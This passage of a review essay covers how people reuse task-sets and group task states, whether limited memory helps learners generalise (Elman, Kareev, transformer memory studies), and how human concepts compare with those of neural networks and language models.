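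The best-fitting limit averaged 3.3 task-sets. In a second experiment, 49 people also saw colours that indicated which rules applied, and the limit averaged 3.2. They adapted about as fast when old rules came with new colours as with familiar ones.

The estimate of about three might have reflected the task instead of people's capacity, because three sets of rules kept returning. Collins and Koechlin therefore ran a session with 30 people in which four sets returned. The estimated limit was still 3.4, and people performed as they had when the rules were always new, so they did not benefit from the repetition. This is good evidence of a limit, although people may also have had less practice with each of the four sets. The limit is close to the three to five chunks that Cowan proposed for working memory.

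People who fail to reuse rules don't always have a small capacity. In the first two experiments, about a third of participants could not recall all three sets of rules afterwards, and they seemed to relearn the rules each time. In the second experiment, these people adapted faster than the others when the rules were new. In the model, both groups had about the same monitoring limit, and the difference came from how readily they accepted a new task-set.

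### Reusing goals and movements separately

Franklin and Frank (2018), in *Compositional clustering in task structure learning*, argue that people need to reuse parts of what they know. They give the example of someone who knows a song on the piano and can learn to play it on the guitar without relearning the tune. The goal stays the same but the movements change, so reusing the whole set of piano rules would be useless.

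In a Markov decision process, the rewards represent the goal and the transitions represent the effects of movements. Franklin and Frank compare a learner that groups contexts by rewards and transitions together with one that groups them by each separately. One of their simulations combines two goal locations with two ways for keys to control movement, making four contexts. The first learner treats these as four different tasks and has nothing to reuse, while the second encounters each goal and each set of controls twice.

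Joint grouping works better when particular controls tend to occur with particular goals. If there were two equally common sets of controls, each always paired with a different goal, the controls would carry 1 bit of information about the goal. The learner could then work out where to go after a few key presses. Separate grouping can still work better when the link is weak or hard to discover.

In *Generalizing to generalize*, people did a similar task, moving around a 6-by-6 grid to find which of several marked locations gave a reward. Many contexts shared the same controls, the same rewarded location or both. The paper reports that people switch flexibly between the two ways of grouping. This flexibility makes sense if people infer how the task is organised, but a fixed preference for the simplest representation would not explain it.

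### Grouping the states of a task

Task-sets group contexts that share rules. People can also group the states within a task, such as the squares of a grid, and treat all states in a group alike. This is called state abstraction. A grouping that helps with one task may not help with the next.

Lehnert, Littman and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, distinguish two kinds. A reward-maximising grouping keeps only what the learner needs to choose well in the current task. For example, it may merge states in which each action has the same value, or in which the same action is best. A reward-predictive grouping φ also has to predict the rewards that would follow any sequence of actions:

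E[r₁, …, rₜ | s, a₁, …, aₜ] = E[r₁, …, rₜ | φ(s), a₁, …, aₜ]

Here s is the exact starting state and φ(s) is its group. The expected rewards predicted from the group must be the same as those predicted from the exact state.

In a game on a three-by-three grid, a player earns one point for moving from the middle column into the right column, which ends the game. Moving right is the best action everywhere, so a grouping that only has to maximise reward can merge all nine squares. But this merged group can't be used to predict rewards correctly. From the left column, moving right, up and right earns 0, 0 and 1. A player who doesn't know the column would predict 1/3, 0 and 1/3, because moving right earns a point from only three of the nine squares. Grouping the squares by column gives the correct prediction, whatever the row.

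Now suppose the next game starts in the left or right column and rewards the player for entering the middle one. A player who still represents the columns has to learn that the reward has moved, but can then reach it in one move. A player who has merged all nine squares can't tell whether to go left or right. If the two starting columns are equally likely, this player can do no better than choose at random, which takes two moves on average. The columns remain useful because they group squares that are alike and don't encode where the reward is. They would also fail if the next game rewarded entering the top row.

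If all nine squares are equally likely, representing the column takes 1.6 bits and representing the single group takes none. In the first game, a learner who wanted only to save memory should therefore merge all the squares into one group. Keeping the columns helps only a learner who may meet other games with the same structure. Lehnert and colleagues support their argument with mathematics and simulations, including one in which a learner reuses the layout of a guitar's fretboard to play new scales. They have no human data, but they point out that drivers who learned to change gear with one hand adapt quickly when the gear lever is on the other side.

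### Choosing which features matter

How a learner can group situations depends on which features they attend to. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 states, but a learner who attends to only two of those features has four states to learn about. *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* gives the example of a museum visitor, who can represent the museum as a map of rooms or, by attending to artistic style, as a map of artists.

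In Collins and Frank's experiments, people had to decide which feature to treat as the context. About half of those in the second experiment chose colour and half chose shape. In the first experiment, the best-fitting model included colour-as-context, shape-as-context and flat structures at once, and gave more weight to whichever predicted rewards better. *Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making* reports neural evidence that the brain can also learn from reward which features to attend to, with similar patterns of activity for related tasks, and suggests that this similarity could help with new tasks that fall between familiar ones.

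According to *Motor Demands Constrain Cognitive Rule Structures*, the movements a task requires, as well as its rewards, affect which rule structure people build.

### Correct inference or saved memory

People may group contexts because the same rules recur across them. If so, grouping is a correct inference, and people would have reason to do it even with unlimited memory. Or they may group contexts because they can't remember a separate set of rules for each one.

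Grouping saves memory when it reduces the number of associations a learner has to store. With m contexts, s stimuli and k task-sets, a flat learner stores m × s associations, while a learner with task-sets stores m + k × s. Collins and Frank simulated a task with 16 contexts, three stimuli and two task-sets, in which a flat learner stores 48 associations and a learner with task-sets stores 22. In their experiment with people, though, using task-sets required more associations than flat learning, six instead of four in training and ten instead of eight once people had learned the test colours.

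People therefore built task-sets that gave them more to store. This is evidence against the idea that they group contexts only when doing so saves memory in the current task. They may instead group contexts out of a general habit that saves memory or speeds up learning in most situations. Anne Collins suggests in the Brown University article that people come to expect structure because the world tends to be organised.

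Limits other than storage could also explain the result. Collins and Frank point out that similar pictures may interfere with one another in memory, and that task-sets might keep them separate. A task-set also replaces one choice among four coloured shapes with two easier choices, first between the colours and then between the shapes. People's errors fit this two-step process. When they made fast errors, they tended to repeat the previous task-set, while in slower errors they used the right set but pressed the wrong key.

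Evidence that people follow the clustering rule would support both explanations equally, because a learner who expects popular rules to return and a learner who wants a short description will favour the same groupings. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for something with probability p, so more probable assignments have shorter descriptions. In the example with four earlier contexts, assigning the next one to the popular set takes 0.7 bits, and assigning it to the other old set takes 2.3 bits.

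Experiments that change the task or the demands on memory are more informative. *Generalizing to generalize* supports the inference explanation, because people's groupings depended on how goals and controls went together. Collins and Koechlin's session with four returning sets of rules supports a limit on how many sets people can monitor, because people stopped benefiting from repetition when they had one more set to monitor. Both explanations can be right if people infer structure well but can consider only a few possibilities at once.

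Building task-sets also seems to affect what else people remember. *Spontaneous Task Structure Formation Results in a Cost to Incidental Memory* reports that people built task-sets even when doing so had no inherent benefit, and that this harmed their memory for the pictures they saw. They may have saved memory by storing the rules in place of details they didn't need. Or finding the rules may have distracted them from the pictures, in which case the poorer memory was a side effect.

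A 2025 study, *Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance*, examined whether people's attentional control, reasoning and working memory were related to the strategies they used on a set of problems. Such correlations can suggest which abilities matter, but people who differ in working memory usually differ in other ways too.

### Do older adults use smaller state spaces?

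Ageing offers another comparison between people with different cognitive abilities. Eppinger, Ruel and Bolenz (2023), in *Diminished State Space Theory of Human Aging*, propose that older adults have trouble with some new technologies because they represent fewer of a task's states and transitions, or represent them less accurately. On a ticket machine, for example, the states are menus, and the user has to learn which button leads to which menu.

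Much of the evidence comes from tasks in which a first choice usually leads to one state but sometimes to another, and a second choice in that state may earn a reward. People can plan using what they know about these transitions, or repeat choices that have earned rewards. Younger adults do some of both, while older adults mostly repeat rewarded choices. Older adults planned less than younger adults even when the usual transition happened 80 per cent of the time, and the age difference was substantial when it happened only 60 per cent of the time.

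Older adults may also simplify the probabilities. In one study that Eppinger and colleagues cite, older adults treated two transitions as almost equally likely when one was five times as likely as the other. Suppose an action is five times as likely to lead to a reward of 10 as to nothing. Its expected value is about 8.3, but someone who treats the two outcomes as equally likely would value it at 5 and wrongly prefer a guaranteed reward of 6.

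If older adults represent the same task more coarsely than younger adults do, the task's structure alone can't explain the difference. A smaller working memory doesn't fully explain it either. Younger adults with better working memory tend to plan more, but one study found no such relationship among older adults, and the age difference remained after the researchers controlled for working memory. Trouble with probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because older adults also planned less in tasks where each action always led to the same state. Eppinger and colleagues suggest that the aging brain may become worse at replaying sequences of states, which could make a task's structure harder to learn, but they note that researchers have yet to test this link directly in older adults.

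## Whether limited capacity helps learners generalise

Representing fewer of a task's states seems to make planning harder for older adults, but some psychologists argue that limited capacity can help learners generalise, or handle new cases well. A learner who cannot store every detail has to rely on regularities, which may still hold in a new case when the details do not.

Suppose a town has ten cafés, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being open on any given evening. One visitor tries each café once, remembers every result and expects the same next time. This visitor is right 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Another visitor remembers only that most cafés were open, expects every café to be open, and is right 80 per cent of the time. But if eight of the cafés are always open and two have closed for good, the visitor who remembers everything is always right, while the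 other is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

Forgetting helps in the first town because the differences between the cafés were due to chance. The visitor with the better memory could do just as well by ignoring those differences. An ideal learner with accurate expectations can always ignore information, so a limit can help only a learner with some other weakness, in this case overfitting, which means treating chance features of past cases as if they will recur.

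A small memory might also help by filtering what a beginner takes in, so that they learn simple patterns first. Limited capacity could also force several tasks to share one representation, much as a penalty on information makes an agent take the same action in several states. Learning one task would then help with the others.

### Starting small

Children usually master a language more fully than people who begin it as adults, even though adults have better memories. In 1990 Elissa Newport proposed that children succeed partly because they take in less, an idea known as "less is more". Suppose a word has three parts, such as a root and two endings, and so does its meaning. An adult who catches all of them could link any combination of the word's parts to any combination of the meaning's parts, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 possible links. A child who retains one part of each has only one link to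 consider. That link will often be wrong, but correct links recur across words more consistently than wrong ones.

The human evidence is indirect. *Beyond Static and Linear* cites findings that adults learn artificial languages better after simplified input, and that children, unlike adults, tend to turn inconsistent input into consistent rules. The first finding concerns what learners hear, not how much they can remember. Turning inconsistent input into rules helps only if the inconsistencies are mistakes, as with the cafés that were closed by chance. Children's advantage may also have a cause other than limited capacity. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) produced a critical period, a window in which learning works best, by making a model's connections harder to change partway through training.

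The best-known support for "less is more" comes from artificial neural networks. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained networks to read an artificial language one word at a time and predict the next word. With each new word, a network also received its own previous internal state, which gave it a kind of memory. It needed this memory for sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", where "see" has to agree with "boys".

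When Elman trained networks on the full language from the start, they failed to learn it. They sometimes matched a verb with a distant subject but then got a nearby pair wrong. He then tried starting with 10,000 simple sentences and raising the share of complex ones over five stages. He also tried keeping the full language but erasing the network's memory after every three or four words, then lengthening this interval in stages until he stopped erasing it. Both methods worked, although the network with limited memory needed 12 passes through the data in its first stage instead of five.

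With a window of three or four words, Elman's network could learn only from short sentences and fragments. These were enough for it to learn to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so what it learns early restricts which solutions it can reach later. Elman concluded that the early limit kept the network away from bad solutions and so made up for a weakness in the training method.

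The same weakness can make starting small harmful. Elman's example is exclusive-or, the rule "one or the other but not both". A network that first sees only the cases with one feature or neither will usually learn ordinary "or", which fits those cases but also allows both. When the case with both features appears, the network can't correct itself. A filter therefore helps only if the early cases lead the learner towards the full rule.

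### Networks that did not need to start small

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit of starting with simple sentences. They trained 240 networks on six versions of a language like Elman's. Half began with simple sentences, and the other half trained on 75 per cent complex sentences throughout. Starting simple did not help with any version, and overall it made the final predictions worse. It particularly hindered networks trained on the version most like Elman's, which had grammatical rules but no restrictions on meaning.

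Elman started his networks with connection weights between −0.001 and 0.001, while Rohde and Plaut used weights between −1 and 1. A word that reaches a unit through a weight of 0.001 moves the unit's activity from 0.5 to only 0.50025, but a weight of 1 moves it to 0.73. Elman's networks may therefore have begun with almost no usable memory of earlier words, which could explain why they needed help.

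The 1997 experiments introduced the sentences in stages but did not limit memory, so they directly test only one of Elman's remedies. But Rohde and Plaut's explanation applies to both. They argue that recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in, learn simple regularities before complex ones anyway, so these networks need neither remedy. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), Rohde and Plaut again failed to find the advantage.

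A limit did seem to help recurrent networks avoid overfitting. Stefan Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, attributed the poor generalisation of large networks to overfitting. To address this, he enlarged the recurrent layer but left its connections random and untrained. The network could then hold plenty of information about the current sentence, but had fewer trainable connections in which to store the quirks of its training data. This suggests that a learner can benefit from less long-term storage without having a small working memory.

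### Memory limits in language models

Most of today's language models use transformers, networks that can access every word within a long window equally well, whereas recurrent networks gradually lose information about older words. Transformers therefore have no built-in tendency to learn from nearby words first, so Rohde and Plaut's explanation may not apply to them.

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, restricted a language model's working memory at the start of training and relaxed the restriction exponentially. Their model did better on tests of grammar than models with unlimited memory or a fixed limit. By the end of training, it had the same full access to earlier words as the unlimited model, so the difference between them must come from how it learned. This supports Elman's memory experiment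 more than one would expect from Rohde and Plaut's results.

A permanent limit can help too. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, made a transformer's access to earlier words fade with distance. When the fading began immediately, the model predicted words slightly less well and made spelling errors, because it was losing information about the letters within a word. When the last three to seven words stayed intact and only older ones faded, prediction improved.

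The models were trained in ten pairs, with the same starting weights and order of data within each pair, so the comparison was well controlled. On a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage points after training on 10 million words and by 2.3 points after 100 million. Agreement between subjects and verbs improved, for example, but knowledge of irregular word forms did not. The gain in predicting words was only about as large as the usual difference between two training runs.

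Thamma and Heilbron's simplest explanation for the advantage of fading memory is that most grammatical relations hold between nearby words. A transformer can learn this from enough data, but fading memory makes it favour nearby words from the start. They expect the advantage to shrink when models train on billions of words, although it was larger with 100 million words than with 10 million.

That comparison also makes overfitting a less likely explanation. The models went through the smaller collection about 200 times and the larger one about 20 times, so they had more opportunity to memorise the smaller one. If fading memory helped mainly by preventing memorisation, one would expect a bigger gain with the smaller collection. Oddly, although fading memory is more like human memory, the models that had it were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

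### Correlations in small samples

Limited memory may also help by making people rely on small samples. People who can keep only about seven cases in mind have to judge from those cases whether two things go together. Kareev (2000), in *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations*, argues that this helps them notice strong correlations, because a strong correlation usually looks even stronger in a small sample.

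For two yes-or-no features, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose the features are dark clouds in the morning and rain in the afternoon. Then a is the number of days with both, b the number with clouds only, c the number with rain only, and d the number with neither. If clouds and rain each occur on half of all days, and 80 per cent of days have both or neither, the true correlation is 0.6.

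In a sample of seven days, the correlation exceeds 0.6 if at most one day is a mismatch and the sample includes both cloudy and clear days and both wet and dry days. This happens in 56 per cent of samples. The correlation is below 0.6 in 41 per cent, and in the remaining 3 per cent one of the features never varies, so the correlation cannot be calculated. The average across samples is still about 0.6, because a correlation cannot rise above 1 but can fall far below 0.6. Kareev and colleagues (1997) point out in *Through a Narrow Window* that this skew increases as samples get smaller.

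Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that Kareev had looked only at cases where a correlation exists. Small samples also produce more false alarms, meaning strong correlations between unrelated things. The table compares samples of 7 and 14 days for someone who reports a link whenever the sample correlation is above a cut-off. Hits are the percentage of samples that lead to a report when the true correlation is 0.6, and false alarms are the percentage when it is zero.

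| Cut-off | Hits, 7 days | False alarms, 7 days | Hits, 14 days | False alarms, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.8 | 11.2 | 70.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 6.1 | 50.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 49.3 | 5.0 | 39.4 | 0.5 |

When scored by hits minus false alarms, the larger sample does better at a cut-off of 0.5, by 67 to 54. The smaller one scores slightly higher at 0.6 and about five points higher at 0.7. Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, found a similar pattern when they simulated samples of five and ten. The smaller samples did better with cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9, and the larger ones with cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.7.

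Kareev replied in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005) that the benefits and harms of each outcome justify his original analysis. Missing a real correlation may be much worse than imagining one, but a person with more data can reduce misses by being less strict. Someone who reports a link when at most two of seven days are mismatches gets 85 per cent hits and 23 per cent false alarms. Allowing up to four mismatches in 14 days gives 87 per cent hits and 9 per cent false alarms, which is better however bad each error is.

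Small samples can therefore help people who use a strict cut-off and don't adjust it, or who need to decide before more cases arrive. But deciding early doesn't require a small memory, since anyone can stop after seven cases. Cahan and Mor, in *The effect of working memory capacity limitations on the intuitive assessment of correlation*, also argue that Kareev's assumptions don't imply the same bias in everyone. Limited capacity may make a correlation look stronger or weaker, depending on the person.

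### Sharing representations between tasks

Limited capacity might also help by making learners apply what they learned on one task to others, as people do when they reuse a task-set. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen examine the drawbacks of sharing learning between tasks.

Suppose a person sees the word "red" printed in green ink, and can respond to either the ink or the word, by speaking or by pressing a key. This makes four possible tasks. Suppose also that learning to recognise the ink colours takes 100 trials, and connecting them to each kind of response takes another 10. If speaking and key-pressing use the same representation of ink colour, the person learns both ink tasks in 120 trials, rather than the 220 they would need with a separate representation for each.

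When a person tries to name the ink colour of a word and press a key for the word at the same time, the representations of the colour and the word both have to be active. Each is connected to both speech and key presses, so the colour also influences which key the person presses, and the word influences what they say. To avoid mixing up the answers, the person has to do one task at a time or practise until the tasks have separate pathways.

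On this account, sharing representations between tasks causes people's inability to do many things at once, rather than resulting from it. A network with plenty of room may still share representations because sharing makes learning faster. Musslick, Cohen and their colleagues found that even modest overlap sharply limits how many tasks a network can perform together, and that enlarging the network raises this number only slowly. Limited multitasking may therefore be a side effect of the sharing that helps people learn and transfer skills quickly. This is a theoretical argument supported by simulations, and it doesn't rule out other causes of poor multitasking, such as being physically unable to say two things at once.

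### Keeping relations and dropping the items

Some rules concern only how items relate to one another. For example, "the first and last are the same" applies to both the syllables "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo". In 2024 Taylor Webb and colleagues described the relational bottleneck, a way to build networks that learn such rules. One part of the network compares the items, and the part that learns the rule receives only the results of the comparisons.

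If 1 means "same" and 0 means "different", comparing each syllable of "ga ti ga" with all three gives

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The syllables "wo fe wo" produce the same table, so a network that has learned the rule from one sequence can apply it to the other without further training. In 2021 Webb, Ishan Sinha and Cohen tested an early network of this type on pictures of written characters. It learned rules from as few as five characters and applied them almost perfectly to 95 new ones, while standard networks did much worse.

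Three syllables drawn at random from 100 carry about 20 bits. The table of comparisons can take only five forms, so it carries at most 2.3 bits. But a limit of 2.3 bits would not by itself make a network learn the rule, because the network could use those bits to record roughly what the first syllable was. The network generalises well because of which information it receives, not how little. Restricting the input to comparisons is also useless for tasks that depend on the items themselves, such as recognising one's own name.

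### Large networks that generalise

Very large neural networks are the main counterexample to the idea that learners need limited capacity to generalise. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained networks on photographs with random labels. The networks learned all the labels, so they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new photographs correctly. Something other than limited capacity must have led them to learn useful patterns.

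Making a network larger can reduce overfitting. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that errors on new cases may rise as a network grows, peak when it is just large enough to fit all its training examples, and then fall again as it grows further.

One explanation is that training has its own bias towards simple solutions. Suppose a tiny network predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and y = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example, including (0, 5) and (10, −15). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at zero, w₁ stays twice as large as w₂ and training stops at (2, 1). Training reaches only this pair, which has the smallest sum of squares of all those that fit, even though the network can represent the others.

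The design of a network can also favour simplicity. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported that networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. A learner can therefore prefer simple rules, as the Rational Rules model of concept learning does, without having limited memory. But a bias towards simplicity does not guarantee good generalisation, because the simple rule may be wrong, as "or" is when a network has to learn exclusive-or.

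### Conditions for a useful limit

Limits seem to help most when data are scarce and the learner has no other reason to ignore misleading details. Storing less about past cases reduces overfitting when those cases differ mostly by chance. A short memory for words suits languages in which related words are usually close together. It helps transformers more than recurrent networks, which already favour recent words. A learner applying a rule to unfamiliar items can benefit from receiving only the relations between those items, however much memory it has.

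A designer can choose a restriction to suit one task, but people use the same working memory for grammar, arithmetic and finding their way home. A small memory that helps a child learn short grammatical patterns could make a long chain of reasoning harder. The grammar results therefore don't imply that people would generalise worse overall if they could remember more. Researchers could test the effect of limited memory more directly by loading adults' memory while they learn, then removing the load and checking whether they handle new cases better than adults who learned without it. Varying the amount of practice within each group would show whether any benefit disappears once learners have enough data.

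## How human concepts compare with those of AI systems

Researchers can't give a person a thousand times more memory or experience, but they can study machines that have that much. If such a machine groups things as people do, human limits probably don't explain the grouping, unless the machine learned it from people.

### The argument from different limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that three limits shape much of the character of human intelligence. People have limited time, so they have to learn quickly from little experience. They have limited computation, so they break problems into parts. And they can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language and teaching, which let knowledge build up over generations.

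AI systems face different limits from people. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Engineers can also add processors to a machine, or copy everything one network has learned into another. Some AI systems do share the human limit of having few examples to learn from, such as a program that has to diagnose a rare disease from a handful of known cases. But if limits shape concepts, we have reason to expect different concepts where the limits differ.

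### Arguments for convergence

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that most details of a system have no effect on things far away from it. For example, predicting how hard a balloon presses against a hand requires the pressure of the gas inside but not the position of every molecule. Even a learner with a huge memory would gain almost nothing by storing the other details. Wentworth expects many kinds of learner, including people and AI systems, to arrive at roughly the same summaries of a system.

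In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a similar claim about neural networks, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *MAME*, a later study of human and machine vision). To test this, they found each item's nearest neighbours in two networks and counted how many the networks had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. *MAME* found that people and networks matched well on high-level features of images but not on low-level ones.

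A third reason for agreement is that language models learn from human writing. They could pick up human categories from it even if those categories reflect human limits.

| Argument | As machines gain capacity | Machines that learn without human data |
|---|---|---|
| Different limits | Less like people | Unlike people |
| Shared world | More like people | Like people |
| Human text | More like people, on what people write about | Unlike people |

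The last column separates the arguments best, but most of the evidence comes from machines that learned from human words or labels.

### What one alignment score can hide

Many comparisons use an odd-one-out task. A person or a network gets three objects and picks the one least like the others, which leaves the other two as a pair. Researchers often model the probability of pairing objects i and j, with k left over, as

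P(i,j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

To get the similarity Sᵢⱼ, one multiplies the two objects' weights on each feature and adds up the results.

A person and a network can pair objects the same way at the same rate while relying on different features. In a hypothetical example, a person gives a weight of 1.5 to being food and 0.5 to being red and round, while a network reverses these weights. Given a tomato, a red apple and a blue van, both pair the tomato with the apple 86 per cent of the time. When a banana and a red ball replace the apple and the van, the person pairs the tomato with the banana 81 per cent of the time, and the network pairs it with the ball equally often.

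A score also depends on which layer, or stage of processing, in a network is compared with human behaviour. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the best-matching layer varied markedly between networks, from a middle layer in some to the last layer in others.

A high score could mean that a machine draws the same category boundaries as people, relies on the same features, or uses its concepts in the same way in new tasks. A machine can match people in one of these ways but not the others, so it is better to test them separately.

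### Where the boundaries fall

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic 1970s data on human categories. The data cover 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", in 34 categories. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers sorted each model's embeddings of the items into clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm. They measured how much information the clusters shared with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

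The models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million adjustable weights, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. Two much simpler methods from 2013 and 2014 scored almost as high as modern models. A large model therefore doesn't seem necessary for agreement on boundaries, and in these results larger models were not clearly closer to human categories or further from them.

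Networks that process images have more trouble with broad categories. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three. Some sets contained broadly different things, such as a dog, a fish and a lorry, some contained three things from one category, and some contained two from one category and one from another. They scored each network by how often it matched the majority's choice, which guessing would do 33 per cent of the time.

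| Objects in the set | Networks before retraining (%) | Networks after retraining (%) | Agreement between people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| All from one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | Up to 93 | 89 |

Before retraining, the networks did best when a category boundary determined the answer. On broad comparisons, one network was barely better than chance. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Two Google language models that also accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks.

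The researchers retrained the networks by adjusting a large vision model to imitate human similarity judgements, having it judge many new sets of photographs, and training the other networks on its answers. On broad comparisons, the retrained networks' scores could then exceed the agreement between people, because the networks had to match the majority's judgement and individuals often differ from it.

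Retraining changed what the networks had learned but not their size, so their capacity can't be the main reason for the original gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the gap to the usual training objectives, which reward a network for distinguishing between similar things. A network can learn to tell two breeds of dog apart without learning that a dog is more like a fish than like a lorry.

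### What lies inside the boundaries

People consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin as an example of a bird. Shani and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of more typical members in language models are also closer to the embedding of the category name. This closeness had a correlation with human typicality ratings of 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. The layers that best recovered the categories matched the typicality ratings less well, so a researcher who tested only those layers would underestimate how much the model encodes about typicality.

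This test is indirect because it compares people's ratings with distances between words in the models' embeddings. Having the models rate the same items would be a closer comparison. Because the test required access to embeddings, Shani and colleagues also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

They draw a stronger conclusion from a measure that combines compression with the spread of each cluster:

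L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from the cluster's centre)

Here I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, and a lower L is better. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more meaning.

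However, they measured distances in the models' own embeddings, and k-means chooses clusters to keep those distances small. Suppose a model places four animals along a line according to how they move, with a sparrow at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 3 and a seal at 4. Grouping the fliers together and the swimmers together gives an average squared distance of 0.25 from each group's mean, while grouping birds and mammals gives 2.25. If people place the sparrow at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 3 and the seal at 4, the two values swap. Both groupings carry 1 bit, so the model's grouping looks more efficient under the model's distances, and the human grouping looks more efficient under human distances. The comparison therefore can't show that human concepts are less efficient, which would have been a problem for resource-rational accounts.

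Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, searched for a small set of features that could predict people's odd-one-out choices, and another set that could predict a neural network's. They used 4.7 million human judgements of 1,854 objects, which came from 12,340 people according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). They also generated 20 million choices from VGG-16, a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

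The analysis produced 68 features for people and 70 for the network. The overall patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55. However, people's features mostly concerned what things are, such as food or technology, while more of the network's features concerned how things look or mixed the two. Even features that seemed to match could differ. The network's "animal" feature was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. In many cases people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, as in the example with the tomato and the apple.

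The similar number of features is weak evidence of convergence, since the method tends to produce small sets of features whatever it analyses. The bias towards appearance is more informative. It also appeared in four other networks, including CLIP, which had learned to match images with written descriptions, though it was smaller there.

Language models seem closer to people on this task. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) applied a similar analysis to two models that are now several generations old, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, the second of which also accepts images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they derived 66 features for people and 66 for each model, and the models' features aligned strongly with people's and with activity in brain areas that respond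 to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that models that accept images matched human choices better than those that don't.

Models that learn only from text tend to miss what things look and feel like. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that such models predicted people's odd-one-out choices less accurately than agreement between people would allow, and that they differed from people on visual features. Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts and found that they agreed well on features such as emotion but not on sensation and movement. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, an advantage associated with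 its training on images.

Networks trained on photographs rely too much on appearance, while those trained on text represent too little information about it. These differences depend on the type of training data, so they are poor evidence for or against an effect of limited memory or computation.

### Whether human-like concepts help machines

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested their retrained networks on new tasks. When the networks had to learn each class from a single labelled photograph, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

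Concepts that suit people also helped systems without human limits, but this may not support the shared-world argument, because people defined the classes in these tests. A network that organises animals as people do has an advantage when the new task is to find more of what people call animals. A fairer test would use outcomes that don't depend on human categories, such as which materials break under a load.

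### Learning from human words

The same difficulty affects most of the results so far. VGG-16 learned 1,000 classes that people had chosen, and language models learn from text that uses human categories such as birds, furniture and relatives. If people use the word "bird" partly because finer distinctions take too much effort, a model will learn the coarse category from their writing, even if it could easily have learned finer ones. The model's agreement with people would then reflect human limits, even though the model doesn't share them.

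The colour-naming experiments with language models showed that invented words don't fully solve the problem, because a model may still use what it has learned about colour. Networks that learn from unlabelled photographs are a better test. DINOv2, a network of this type, came closest to people on broad comparisons, at 57 per cent, among the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined before retraining. This suggests that images themselves contain some human-like structure, although people still chose what to photograph.

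### Chess concepts from a machine

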